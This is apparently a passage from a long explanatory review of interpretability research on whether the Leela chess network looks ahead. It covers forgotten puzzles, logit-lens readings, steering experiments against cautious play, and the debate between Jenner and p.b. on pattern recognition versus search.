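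The policy output alone would produce much of this separation. It scores each move from its source and target squares, so information about two moves between different squares has to be in different places. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features increasingly gather on a move's own two squares in later layers, with almost all their effect there by layer 14. Overlap was highest when the moves shared a starting square, as we would expect if much of the separation comes from this layout. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the parallelism fits the design of the output.

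The low overlap in confident positions is even weaker evidence about whether the network compares moves. If the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the runner-up has a probability of at most 10%, so the network may have little to compare.

Separate pathways do not count against search either, because a tree search also scores each candidate separately and compares the scores only at the end. BT4's pathways would be lines in a search if each score depended on where its line led. The pathway for the knight sacrifice contains some of this dependence, through the rook on h4, but many of the features in the h7 case describe what the pieces attack and defend now. The overlap figures do not show whether a pathway carries information about future positions or only about the current one. Running the same measurement on a weak network with the same kind of output would help, because similar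 separation there would suggest that it comes from the kind of output and not from any comparison of lines.

### Long mates do not require equally long look-ahead

BT4 solves many combinations that are longer than the look-ahead found in T82. Lin and colleagues found that it solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. They used 20,000 puzzles of each length, except for mates in five, where they had 5,000. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same version of BT4, and their results for the first four lengths are within four percentage points of these. For mates in five they found 58.0%, almost 13 points lower.

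That gap affects how steeply performance seems to fall as mates get longer. Dividing the solve rate for mates in five by the rate for mates in four gives a rough chance of finding the first move of a mate in five. This is about 75% using the figures from Miłosz and colleagues, and 91% (70.7 / 77.6) using those from Lin and colleagues. The higher estimate suggests that the network handles the longest mates about as well as expected from its results on shorter ones, while the lower one suggests a continuing decline.

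A mate in five is nine moves long, counting both sides' moves, which is two more than the longest lines in Cruz's study. But a network that starts afresh after each reply can find the first move without representing the ninth, since a forcing check may look best for reasons that are visible much sooner. Failures are equally hard to interpret, because many are near misses. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of BT4's failures, the right move was its second choice.

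### Stronger play uses deeper layers, whatever the length of the puzzle

If a network used its later layers to look further ahead, stronger play might depend more on those layers, especially in long combinations. Litman tested a similar idea on Maia-3 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 to predict the moves people play on Lichess, with the players' ratings as part of its input. Changing the ratings makes the network imitate weaker or stronger players without any change to its parameters.

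Litman used the version with 23 million parameters, which has eight layers of 16 heads. At each rating from 700 to 2500, in steps of 100, Litman removed every head in turn and measured the change in a move's score. The average depth of the calculation is then

Σ (layer × effect of removing its heads) / Σ (effect of removing its heads)

For example, if the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3, those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1, and the heads in all other layers have no effect, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

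As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at all 18 steps. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders. Blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move cannot explain the result.

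The length of a puzzle did not predict the size of the shift. Litman compared each solution with the network's best alternative move in the same position and recorded the extra shift. It was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two, 0.12 for mates in three and 0.10 for very long puzzles without a mate, with overlapping margins of error. Sacrifices, where Leela's look-ahead is clearest, showed no detectable extra shift. The knight fork had the largest, at 0.51 layers, even though it wins the queen on the player's next turn.

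Litman notes that the direction matches research on human players, whose planning depth grows with expertise. But layers are stages of calculation, not future moves, and the experiment did not test whether Maia-3 represents later moves at all. Two of the heads that gain the most influence, in layers 5 and 7, account for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at a rating of 2500. The one in layer 5 mainly connects valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could attack them. This suggests that the deeper layers compute the geometry of the next move more precisely, rather than a longer line of play.

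## Does Leela play the winning move it has found?

Leela does not always play the winning move it has found. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer of its network ranks the winning move first, but the full network plays a different move. Jenner and colleagues did not know how look-ahead combines with simpler rules of thumb. Sandmann and colleagues studied positions where the two seem to conflict, and concluded that look-ahead finds the winning move but a late preference for cautious play overrides it. The winning move clearly loses its lead in these puzzles, but it is clear in only some of them whether look-ahead had put it first.

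### Reading a move before the pass is finished

The logit lens is easy to apply to most current language models, because each layer adds its result to a running total, and the output layer can be applied to that total at any point. T82 also normalises the total after every attention part and every feed-forward part. For each square, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The output layer is trained on totals that have gone through every layer's normalisation, so a total taken straight from layer 6 is in the wrong form.

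Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the pass run to the end but set the contributions of the later layers to zero. Normally, an attention part updates a square's list *h* by

h ← normalise(2.34 · h + attention(h))

After the chosen layer, this becomes

h ← normalise(2.34 · h)

and the feed-forward parts change in the same way. The learned weights of the normalisation stay, but the learned constants go, because they too are something the later layers add. Keeping them would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

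A common alternative is to train a small decoder for each layer. These decoders learn to reproduce the network's final answer, so they would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find. Their own method still gives only an interpretation of each layer's state. The network never acts on the move ranked highest after layer 6, and later layers may use information from layer 6 that the output layer cannot read.

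### A mate that disappears in the last two layers

In one puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The lens gives these probabilities (layers count from 0, so layer 13 is the last but one):

| Read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input only | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | Under 0.1% |
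| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The mating move ranks first at every layer from 0 to 13 and then drops to fourth. The network retreats its queen instead, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The network's second and third choices are quiet moves of the queen and a rook to d7.

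Other cases are milder. A rook sacrifice that wins material falls from 88.0% after layer 10 to 12.1%, but the two rook moves that overtake it at least keep the game level. In another puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate in two gets 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%.

### The intermediate layers play weak chess

Sandmann and colleagues measured how good each layer's choices are by running a tournament in which each layer was a separate player and always played its top move. Each pair played 400 games. On the rating scale used, Leela's policy scores 2292.

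| Read after | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

The ratings show three phases. Up to layer 5, strength rises quickly while the favoured moves change erratically. From layer 6 to layer 10, little changes, and the rating rises by only 85 points. From layer 11 to the final output, it rises by more than 1,100. Bots that played each layer's moves against other bots on Lichess showed much the same progression.

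The final layer alone adds about 600 Elo, so whatever its effect on the mate on f1, stopping the network one layer early would rescue some winning moves but lose many more. In one solved puzzle, the probability of a winning knight fork rises from 1.7% after layer 12 to 24.4% after layer 13 and 65.3% in the final output.

### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one that some intermediate layer solves but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues found such puzzles in T82 and in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran their causal experiments only on T82.

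T82 solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Figures from a later experiment imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures, or around 40%, were forgotten puzzles. In the other failures, no layer had the solution.

For a larger sample, they went through about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met these conditions:

- The solution is at least three moves long.
- The weak network that Jenner's team had used gives the first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.
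- The right first move leads at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.
- Once that move is on the board, the full network gives more than 50% to each of the player's later moves when its turn comes.

The last condition excludes puzzles in which Leela can't follow the winning line even after it has begun, but it doesn't guarantee that the network found the line in advance. The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles to compare with the 23,601 solved ones.

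In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. BT4 similarly passed over the checkmate on h7 for a more conservative continuation. In one forgotten puzzle, however, the network passes up a queen sacrifice that leads to mate and captures on a7 with the queen, apparently to win material.

### Is look-ahead at work in these puzzles?

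If look-ahead had failed, the network's internal state should show little trace of the winning line. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests that Jenner's team had used on solved puzzles. They patched squares, cut a link in the attention head L12H12, and trained a probe to find the third move.

Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with the 3rd move's target square having a distinctly large effect until about layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller because the model gives the right move less probability to begin with, so patching can't lower it as much. To estimate how common look-ahead is, Sandmann and colleagues compared each puzzle's effect with the effects of patching random squares. The puzzle's effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the random effects in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

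The result for L12H12 also holds in forgotten puzzles. Cutting the single link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them. In 61.6% of them, cutting this link lowers the log odds more than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In the f1 puzzle, it reduces the mate's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still raises the probability of a move that the network ends up rejecting.

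The probe finds the 3rd move's target square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Some of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten set. The probe requires the 1st move's target square as an input, and Leela's own 1st move is wrong by definition in forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues supplied the correct one. The result therefore shows that the network's state connects the winning 1st move to its follow-up, but not that the network had identified the 1st move as winning.

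### A late preference for cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues blame what they call safety priors. A *prior* is a general expectation that the network brings to every position, in this case that cautious moves are usually better. "Safety" here means keeping the king sheltered, keeping pieces out of danger and avoiding sacrifices, not the safety of AI systems.

They looked for this preference with the Stockfish 8 scores that had served as concepts in the probes of AlphaZero. This time the question was not whether the network represents king safety, for example, but whether the moves a layer favours would *increase* it. For a concept *c*, a layer's preference is

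Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a sacrifice that costs 20 points of king safety and 30% to a retreat that gains 10. Its preference is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11. If a later layer reverses the two percentages, its preference is +1.

In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

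This trend alone is weak evidence for an override, because the late layers also play much better, and better players leave fewer pieces hanging. The Stockfish scores describe only the position immediately after the move, so a sound sacrifice would score as reckless. Sandmann and colleagues had to change the preference to test whether it causes the mistakes.

### Steering the network towards bolder moves

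*Steering* means adding a fixed push to a network's internal state. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which small change in the state would raise the final policy's Δc fastest. They averaged this over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get a single direction *v*, a list of 768 numbers scaled to size 1. They then changed the state of every square by

h′ = h + α · S · v

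Here *S* is the average size of a square's list at that layer, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. With α = −0.5, the state moves by half its usual size in the direction that makes the concept matter less. The directions came from ordinary games, not puzzles.

The best setting, applied after layer 13 with α = −0.5, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When they chose the strength on half of the general puzzles and tested it on the other half, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Across all 10,000, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that also appeared in the general set.

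For comparison, steering along 50 random directions helped far less. Steering by the other three cautious or aggressive concepts also worked best when it made the network bolder, though the concept for the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers.

Steering might work just by making captures and checks more attractive, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of 31 concepts was tied to particular types of move, and steering with the more closely tied concepts tended to work better (a correlation of 0.45 with the recovery of forgotten puzzles at layer 13). But the concept for the opponent's threats worked much better than expected from its tie to move types. A general preference for forcing moves therefore explains some of the effect, but probably not all.

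Steering may recover a solution the network had already found, or it may only make the network play bolder moves. On the general set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. In the second group, the lens had detected no earlier solution to recover. Puzzles usually reward bold moves, so a network that plays bolder moves will solve more puzzles even if it calculates no better.

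One experiment does support an override. With steering after layer 2 that gave more weight to the opponent's exposed king, Leela solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, almost as many as with the best late setting. If this early steering had helped the network calculate, the right move should have gained support in the middle layers. But in the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probabilities barely changed in those layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The steering seems mainly to have weakened whatever the final layer does against the winning move.

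Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the components responsible. The feed-forward part of the final layer is a plausible candidate because its output is exceptionally large, but nobody has traced how it would encode caution. A higher puzzle score also does not mean that the steered network plays better chess, since BT4 became much weaker when Miłosz and colleagues trained it on puzzles alone.

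### Did training teach the network to avoid the winning move?

If the search that Leela's policy learned to imitate avoided these sacrifices, the network would be avoiding them because it was trained to. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced T82's training data.

The search put a mean of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, but they most likely never did. The second-to-last layer is closer to the training target than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. This is consistent with the network having a preference that is sound in the positions it trained on but hurts its play in a few unusual ones.

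The complete Leela program mostly repairs the damage, since its search can discover that a neglected move wins. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal program with a version that takes its policy from layer 13. The table shows how often each plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles:

| Positions searched, at most | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
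| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row also shows that the override often happens before the last layer. After layer 13, the right move ranks first in only 43.7% of forgotten puzzles. In the rest, it had ranked first earlier in the network but had already lost the lead.

### What the value output sees

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the right move above those after the alternatives. This comparison requires making each move on the board and running the network again on the result. Evaluating a position after the winning move has been played is easier than finding that move beforehand, so the 97.0% figure doesn't show that one half of the network has the answer while the other half fails to use it.

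In forgotten puzzles, the value output underestimates the chance of winning until the right move is played. Before the move, it gives on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In solved puzzles, it is already 63.0% before the move. The f1 puzzle is an extreme case, where the chance of winning rises from 1.4% to 99.8% when the queen takes on f1.

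Sandmann and colleagues point out that the two outputs are consistent. A position's value is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one. When they calculated this average from the network's move probabilities, the chance of winning came to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. More than half of that 23.0% came from the small probability that the policy still gave to the right move.

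This consistency casts doubt on the claim that the network has solved the puzzle. The value output was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and the search nearly always finds the solution here. If the network had computed a forced win, its value output should therefore indicate one. The late layers may suppress the win in both outputs, since both are computed from the network's final state. Or the network may have computed part of the winning line without establishing that it wins.

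### Could a simple rule have found these moves?

The f1 puzzle itself gives reason for doubt. The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, when the network has had only one round of attention. The next three moves are queen captures on h2, g3 and h4, and the four together have 98% of the probability. A crude bias toward queen captures, one of which happens to force mate, would explain this list.

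The definition of a forgotten puzzle makes such accidents more likely, because the right move has to rank first at only one of many layers. The weaker layers also favor aggressive moves, and almost all the solutions are aggressive. Filtering out puzzles that a weak network finds easy removes some of these accidents, but the f1 puzzle passed the filter.

Sandmann and colleagues tested how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. They took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move leads after layer 13 and cut the link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square in two heads, L12H12 and L13H3. The right move lost its lead in 32.2% of the puzzles, compared with only 8.4% when they instead cut the most heavily used other link in each head. Among puzzles where patching had also detected look-ahead, the figures were 44.4% and 7.5%.

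A shallow preference for captures and checks cannot easily explain that difference, because the effect depends on the square of a later move. But 32.2% of 3,781 is about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the whole collection. The true share is probably higher, since information about the 3rd move can also travel by other routes. For more than half of the collection, the test cannot measure an effect, because the right move had lost its lead before the end of layer 13. Where the move led before layer 12, as in the f1 puzzle, these two heads cannot have caused that lead, because they had not yet run.

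## Is it look-ahead or recognition of familiar patterns?

Leela probably does something between the two. Its network represents specific later moves and uses them to choose the present one, but nobody has shown that it can work out a kind of combination that was absent from its training. The LessWrong user p.b. thinks that only this ability would count as look-ahead, and that the network has instead learned many familiar combinations in detail. p.b. made this argument in a comment on Jenner's post, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a later post by p.b., adds an experiment.

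### A detailed pattern also depends on h4

In the running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and the rook gives checkmate from h4. On p.b.'s account, a network could learn to play the sacrifice without calculating any of this:

1. It learns that a knight move to g6 is often right when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file.
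2. This rule sometimes fails. A black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 could capture the rook on h4.
3. Training corrects these mistakes, so the network gradually adds the exceptions to the rule.
4. To apply the finished rule, the network needs to know whether the rook can safely reach h4 and whether a black piece can reach h6.

Choosing the knight move now depends on information about h4. Overwriting that information would make the move less likely, and a probe could read the rook's destination from the network's internal state. For p.b., the question is "not whether this information is there but how it got there", and the methods Jenner and colleagues used cannot answer it even in principle.

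Testing how the network generalises would answer this question. p.b. defines look-ahead as a general procedure that predicts a move, works out the resulting position, and assesses it. If no training game had included a piece blocking the rook's check, a network with such a procedure could still find the bishop's move to h6 and work out that the sacrifice fails. A network with stored patterns might also compute that the bishop can reach h6, but it would never have learned that this matters for the knight move. p.b. says the network would be unable to find the combination if the whole of it were missing from the training data.

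This is a strong objection to relying on the probe, or on patching h4 alone, but it is weaker against the evidence from attention heads. If the network had a separate rule for every arrangement of pieces, we would not expect one head, L12H12, to link a later move's square to an earlier one in so many different positions. Nor would we expect cutting links in the rook heads to matter mainly when the later move is a rook move. Jenner replied to p.b. with a similar argument, that a broad range of positions share the same mechanisms for considering future moves.

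In reply, p.b. accepted that the network has general parts, such as circuits that compute which squares a piece can reach, but argued that it can build patterns out of them. The shared heads are therefore evidence against narrow, separately memorised patterns, but not against flexible ones. L12H12 fits a flexible pattern quite well, because it works on many different squares but matters mainly in combinations where the opponent captures on the square of the sacrifice.

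The altered positions used for patching provide a limited test of how Leela handles p.b.'s exceptions. When a pawn on h6 spoils the checkmate, Leela no longer chooses the knight move. Using much the same procedure, Sandmann and colleagues found a suitable change for 87.6% of their solved puzzles. This figure does not show how often Leela fails on an exception, because the program picks from a few hundred possible changes and keeps only those that affect Leela's output. A fairer test would use Stockfish to find every small change that refutes the winning move, and count how often Leela then stops choosing it.

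### From a lookup table to a tree search

Jenner doubts that there is a clear boundary between patterns and look-ahead. Suppose that the training data include a single case in which a bishop drops back to h6 to block a rook's checkmate from h4. The network could learn from it that a bishop can block:

- only this checkmate, so that it still gets a rook on h3 wrong
- a rook's checkmate from anywhere on the h-file
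- a rook's checkmate on any file
- a bishop's checkmate as well
- even a rook's attack that would otherwise trap the queen.

Each lesson is broader than the one before, and pattern recognition doesn't obviously become look-ahead at any particular step. Jenner puts all of them on a spectrum from a lookup table that stores an answer for every position to a brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb. The success of such a search would depend only on something like the number of possible moves and the depth of the solution. He thinks Leela is far from both ends but finds it hard to place more exactly.

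According to p.b., every item on that list is pattern recognition. Real look-ahead would give near certainty even about a checkmate unlike any in training. It could also find very deep forced combinations, almost all of which are new because the number of possible lines grows so quickly with depth. p.b. compares this with human play, where a good player checks the conditions for the knight sacrifice and plays it at a glance. Calculating instead means deliberately moving the pieces in one's head, which takes effort and can reveal possibilities that experience would not suggest.

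Because search needs less stored knowledge, p.b. also expects a turning point in training at which a network learning to search starts to discard what it has memorised. Something like this happens in small networks trained for a long time on toy problems, which can switch from memorised answers to a general method (researchers call this *grokking*). In p.b.'s view, Leela has not reached that point. Jenner agrees that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but he sees no turning point on his own spectrum, because a network begins to store less as soon as it moves away from a lookup table.

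### A test on composed problems

Leela's value output can test p.b.'s account. If the network chooses the first move of a combination because it has found the checkmate, its value output should also give a high probability of winning. If it only recognises a promising kind of position, it may choose the right move while its value output still indicates an uncertain result.

The test started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers invent these positions and usually try to make the first move hard to guess, so the problems are unlike the games on which Leela trained. Removing the many problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In most of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty is to find the *fastest* checkmate, which Leela never learned to do. Excluding those left 1,895 problems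 with only one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

| What p.b. measured | Expected if Leela had calculated the win | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right first move | Found reliably, at least in short mates | Found in slightly more than half of the problems |
| Effect of a longer mate | Found less often | Found more often overall |
| Win probability when Leela finds the move | Close to 100%, perhaps lower for long mates | About 40%, whatever the length |
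| Win probability when Leela misses the move | Much lower than when it finds the move | About 30% |
| Win probability when Leela finds the move but White is far behind in material | Still high, because checkmate ends the game | Falls to zero |

The result for length is the hardest to interpret. As p.b. points out, the first move is probably more surprising in short problems, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. The count also includes only the first move, whereas BT4 has to find the whole solution in Lichess puzzles, where its scores do fall as mates get longer. The look-ahead found in Leela fades by the 7th move, which is where a mate in four ends, so it would not make a mate in five easier to find than a mate in eight. The result is good evidence against a deep and reliable search, which Jenner and colleagues never claimed to have found.

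The win probabilities are more telling. The difference between finding and missing the move is only about ten points, and p.b. adds that even this may come from differences between the problems. There is a complication, because Leela's value output behaves roughly like an average over the moves the network might play. Suppose that it gives the mating move 40%, that its chance of winning after that move is 90%, and that the chance after the other moves is 10%. The average is

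0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%

A value near 40% does not prove that Leela misevaluated the mating line, because it may have ranked the right move first without much confidence. But this only partly answers p.b., since a network that had found a forced win should predict a win even if its policy did not strongly favor one move.

On Lichess puzzles, the gap was much larger, at 41 points between the solved and forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues. In the solved puzzles, the average win probability rose from 63.0% to 88.6% after the right move was played. Averaging over the policy's moves gives 70.4%, so about 18 of those 26 points come from the chance that the policy would play something else. Leela's evaluation therefore largely reflects the win in the kind of puzzle where researchers found look-ahead. However, the comparison favours Leela, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the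 network gave the right move a probability of at least 50%, which selects for positions where it is confident.

The last row of the table may be p.b.'s best evidence. A forced checkmate wins regardless of material, yet when White was far behind in material, Leela rated White's chances as almost zero even if it had picked the winning move. Its choice of move in those positions was evidently not based on having established the win.

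### Right moves for the wrong reasons

Jenner largely agrees with this reading of the problems. In a comment on p.b.'s post, he guesses that many of them are so hard that Leela doesn't really know what is going on, and finds the first move partly by luck, because it happens to look natural. His team had discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve to avoid exactly this. If he is right, several other things should be true of p.b.'s problems:

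- Patching and ablation should have smaller effects than in his team's puzzles.
- The weak network should give the right first move a noticeable probability.
- Leela should be much less confident in its choice.
- After finding the first move, Leela should still get some of the later moves wrong fairly often.

Jenner offered to check these predictions if p.b. shared the dataset, but the thread contains no results. Jenner acknowledges that the third prediction is a safe one, because his team had selected puzzles in which Leela was confident. p.b. had also thought of filtering with a weak network, but expected people to object that this would select problems such networks are bad at.

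It is plausible that Leela often finds a difficult first move for superficial reasons. If so, solving a puzzle is poor evidence of look-ahead. Better evidence has to come from examining the network's internal computations, and it applies only to the puzzles researchers have examined this way.

The post's conclusion also goes further than its data support. According to the post, Leela may combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of its skill at solving puzzles or predicting results. The data come from composed problems, and Leela finds the first move in only half of them, so they cannot establish this for puzzles from ordinary games. Jenner objected on similar grounds, though he too finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

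### Withholding one kind of checkmate

In the comment thread, p.b. proposed an experiment that would address the dispute more directly. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move in each position and whether there is a forced checkmate. They would remove one tactical motif, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, from the checkmate training but not from the move training. The network would then have learned to play the combination without having been trained to predict that it ends in checkmate.

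If the network relies on patterns, p.b. argues, it should fail to predict the checkmate, because it has never seen this motif with that label. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own predicted moves to the final position and recognise the checkmate there. If the score is very low, as p.b. expects, it would be fair to conclude that the network had not really learned look-ahead.

Jenner expects the network to predict the checkmate correctly if the motif is very narrow. He is much less sure about a broad motif, such as all *back-rank mates*, in which a rook or queen checkmates a king stuck behind its own pawns. He still thinks a correct prediction is plausible there if the two outputs are simple and share nearly all of the network, as Leela's do. The more separate computation each output has, the less likely he thinks the knowledge is to carry over.

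That dependence on shared parts makes the experiment harder to interpret. Training on moves might teach the shared part of the network a signal that means "this sacrifice works". If the same signal is active in other combinations that end in checkmate, the checkmate output could learn to use it there and then apply it to the missing motif, so the network would pass the test without looking ahead. A network could also fail the test even though it looks ahead when choosing a move, because the result might not be available to the checkmate output. Withholding the motif from the training of both outputs would avoid these problems and test p.b.'s original claim that a network cannot find a combination that is missing from its training.

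That version would be difficult to carry out with Leela's training data. The policy learns from the results of a search, and the search may consider the knight sacrifice in many games where nobody plays it. For example, if Black moves the king off h8 to avoid the combination, the search results for that position still depend on the combination. Researchers would have to remove such positions as well, or generate new training data with a search that cannot use the motif.

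There appears to be no published run of the experiment in either form.

### Where the disagreement is about words

Much of the dispute comes from two definitions of look-ahead, and no experiment can decide which is better. Jenner and colleagues require only that the network represent a future move and use it to choose the present one. By this standard, p.b.'s detailed pattern would count as look-ahead if it included "the rook goes to h4" rather than just "h4 is empty". The probe usually picks out the right square from all 64, which suggests that Leela's state does contain the more specific information. For p.b., look-ahead also has to be a general procedure that works on unfamiliar combinations.

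The two sides agree that Leela does not contain a general tree search free of rules of thumb, and that it did not understand most of the composed problems. Their remaining disagreement is largely about facts, namely how far Leela's handling of future moves extends to combinations that were missing from its training, and how much of its ordinary play depends on that handling. p.b.'s test used unusual positions, but nobody knows which of their motifs appeared in Leela's training. p.b. acknowledges that clear proof would require either control over the training data or much more powerful methods for looking inside the network.

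### Tests with missing or unfamiliar data

The closest later experiment that does control the training data tests a simpler skill, responding to check. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained networks to predict the next move in chess games, using only games without checks. They then gave each network the start of a new game, up to its first check. A player in check must move the king, capture the checking piece or block the check, and the training games contained no examples of such responses.

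The networks ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on all games. This alone could mean only that good replies to a check tend to look like good moves in general. So Marosi and Antal compared the same two quiet moves in pairs of positions, where only the first move answers the check in one position and only the second answers it in the other. A network that always preferred the same move would never be right in both positions, and one that guessed at random in each would be right in both 25% of the time. The smallest network preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% after normal training.

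This counts against a strong form of p.b.'s claim, in which removing a pattern from the training data removes the ability altogether. The networks had learned enough from other positions to handle part, but not all, of a situation they had never seen. In a related experiment, a network read games with checks but was not trained on the replies. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained network. It was fairly good at identifying the best legal reply but often failed to recognise that it had to respond to the check.

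Another result supports the recognition of narrow patterns. Marosi and Antal took a network trained without checks and trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked. In new positions of this kind, the probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Training on examples of blocks raised it to 89%, so the network could learn to block but did not learn this from replies to knight checks.

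None of this tests look-ahead in Leela, because the networks in this experiment read a list of moves instead of a board, and answering a check legally takes only one move. The experiment does show that "never seen in training" is a matter of degree. When Marosi and Antal removed training on positions where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it, they estimated that the remaining data contributed 63% less to answering checks. Removing other training at random reduced that contribution by 19% or 33%. The result of any test that withholds a mating motif would similarly depend on how many related motifs stayed in the training data.

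Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows how well a model can solve chess puzzles after training on many similar ones. KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, was trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves. Its strongest version solved 74.5% of a set of mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles. Tang attributes such scores largely to pattern-matching. A version trained on about 54,700 positions from games between Stockfish programs solved only 2.1%, but the strongest version was trained on some 240 times as many positions, nearly all from puzzles. No test puzzle appeared in the training data, but every type of test puzzle did. The result therefore fits p.b.'s account without ruling out Jenner's.

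In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) instead varied how familiar the positions were. They used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 reached by random legal moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. General-purpose language models released between 2023 and early 2026 played worse as the positions became less familiar. When the pieces were placed at random, models using little or no step-by-step reasoning did no better than random play, and all the models made illegal moves far more often. These models know much less chess than Leela, and Pleiss and colleagues could only estimate what was in their training data. But the same three sets of positions could be used to test Leela's network with its search switched off.

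### Bags of heuristics

Research on other networks has produced the same dispute, often under the name "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a simple rule that covers only some cases. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of such rules instead of a general method. One neuron responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and mainly raises the scores of different ways to write 5. Many overlapping rules like this can often produce the right answer together, though none of them could do arithmetic alone.

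A network can also combine heuristics with something more systematic. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes a network trained on Othello that represents the state of the board internally but also relies on various brittle heuristics to predict moves. Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest a similar mixture, with look-ahead supporting one move and a general preference for caution supporting another. Sandmann and colleagues place their results between work that finds algorithms in networks and work that finds only heuristics.

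*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 LessWrong post, makes the contrast less sharp. It proposes that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. If Leela can do this with "the rook can reach h4" and "the bishop can reach h6", its patterns would achieve some of what p.b. thinks only look-ahead can. How much would depend on which combinations the network can form in a single pass.

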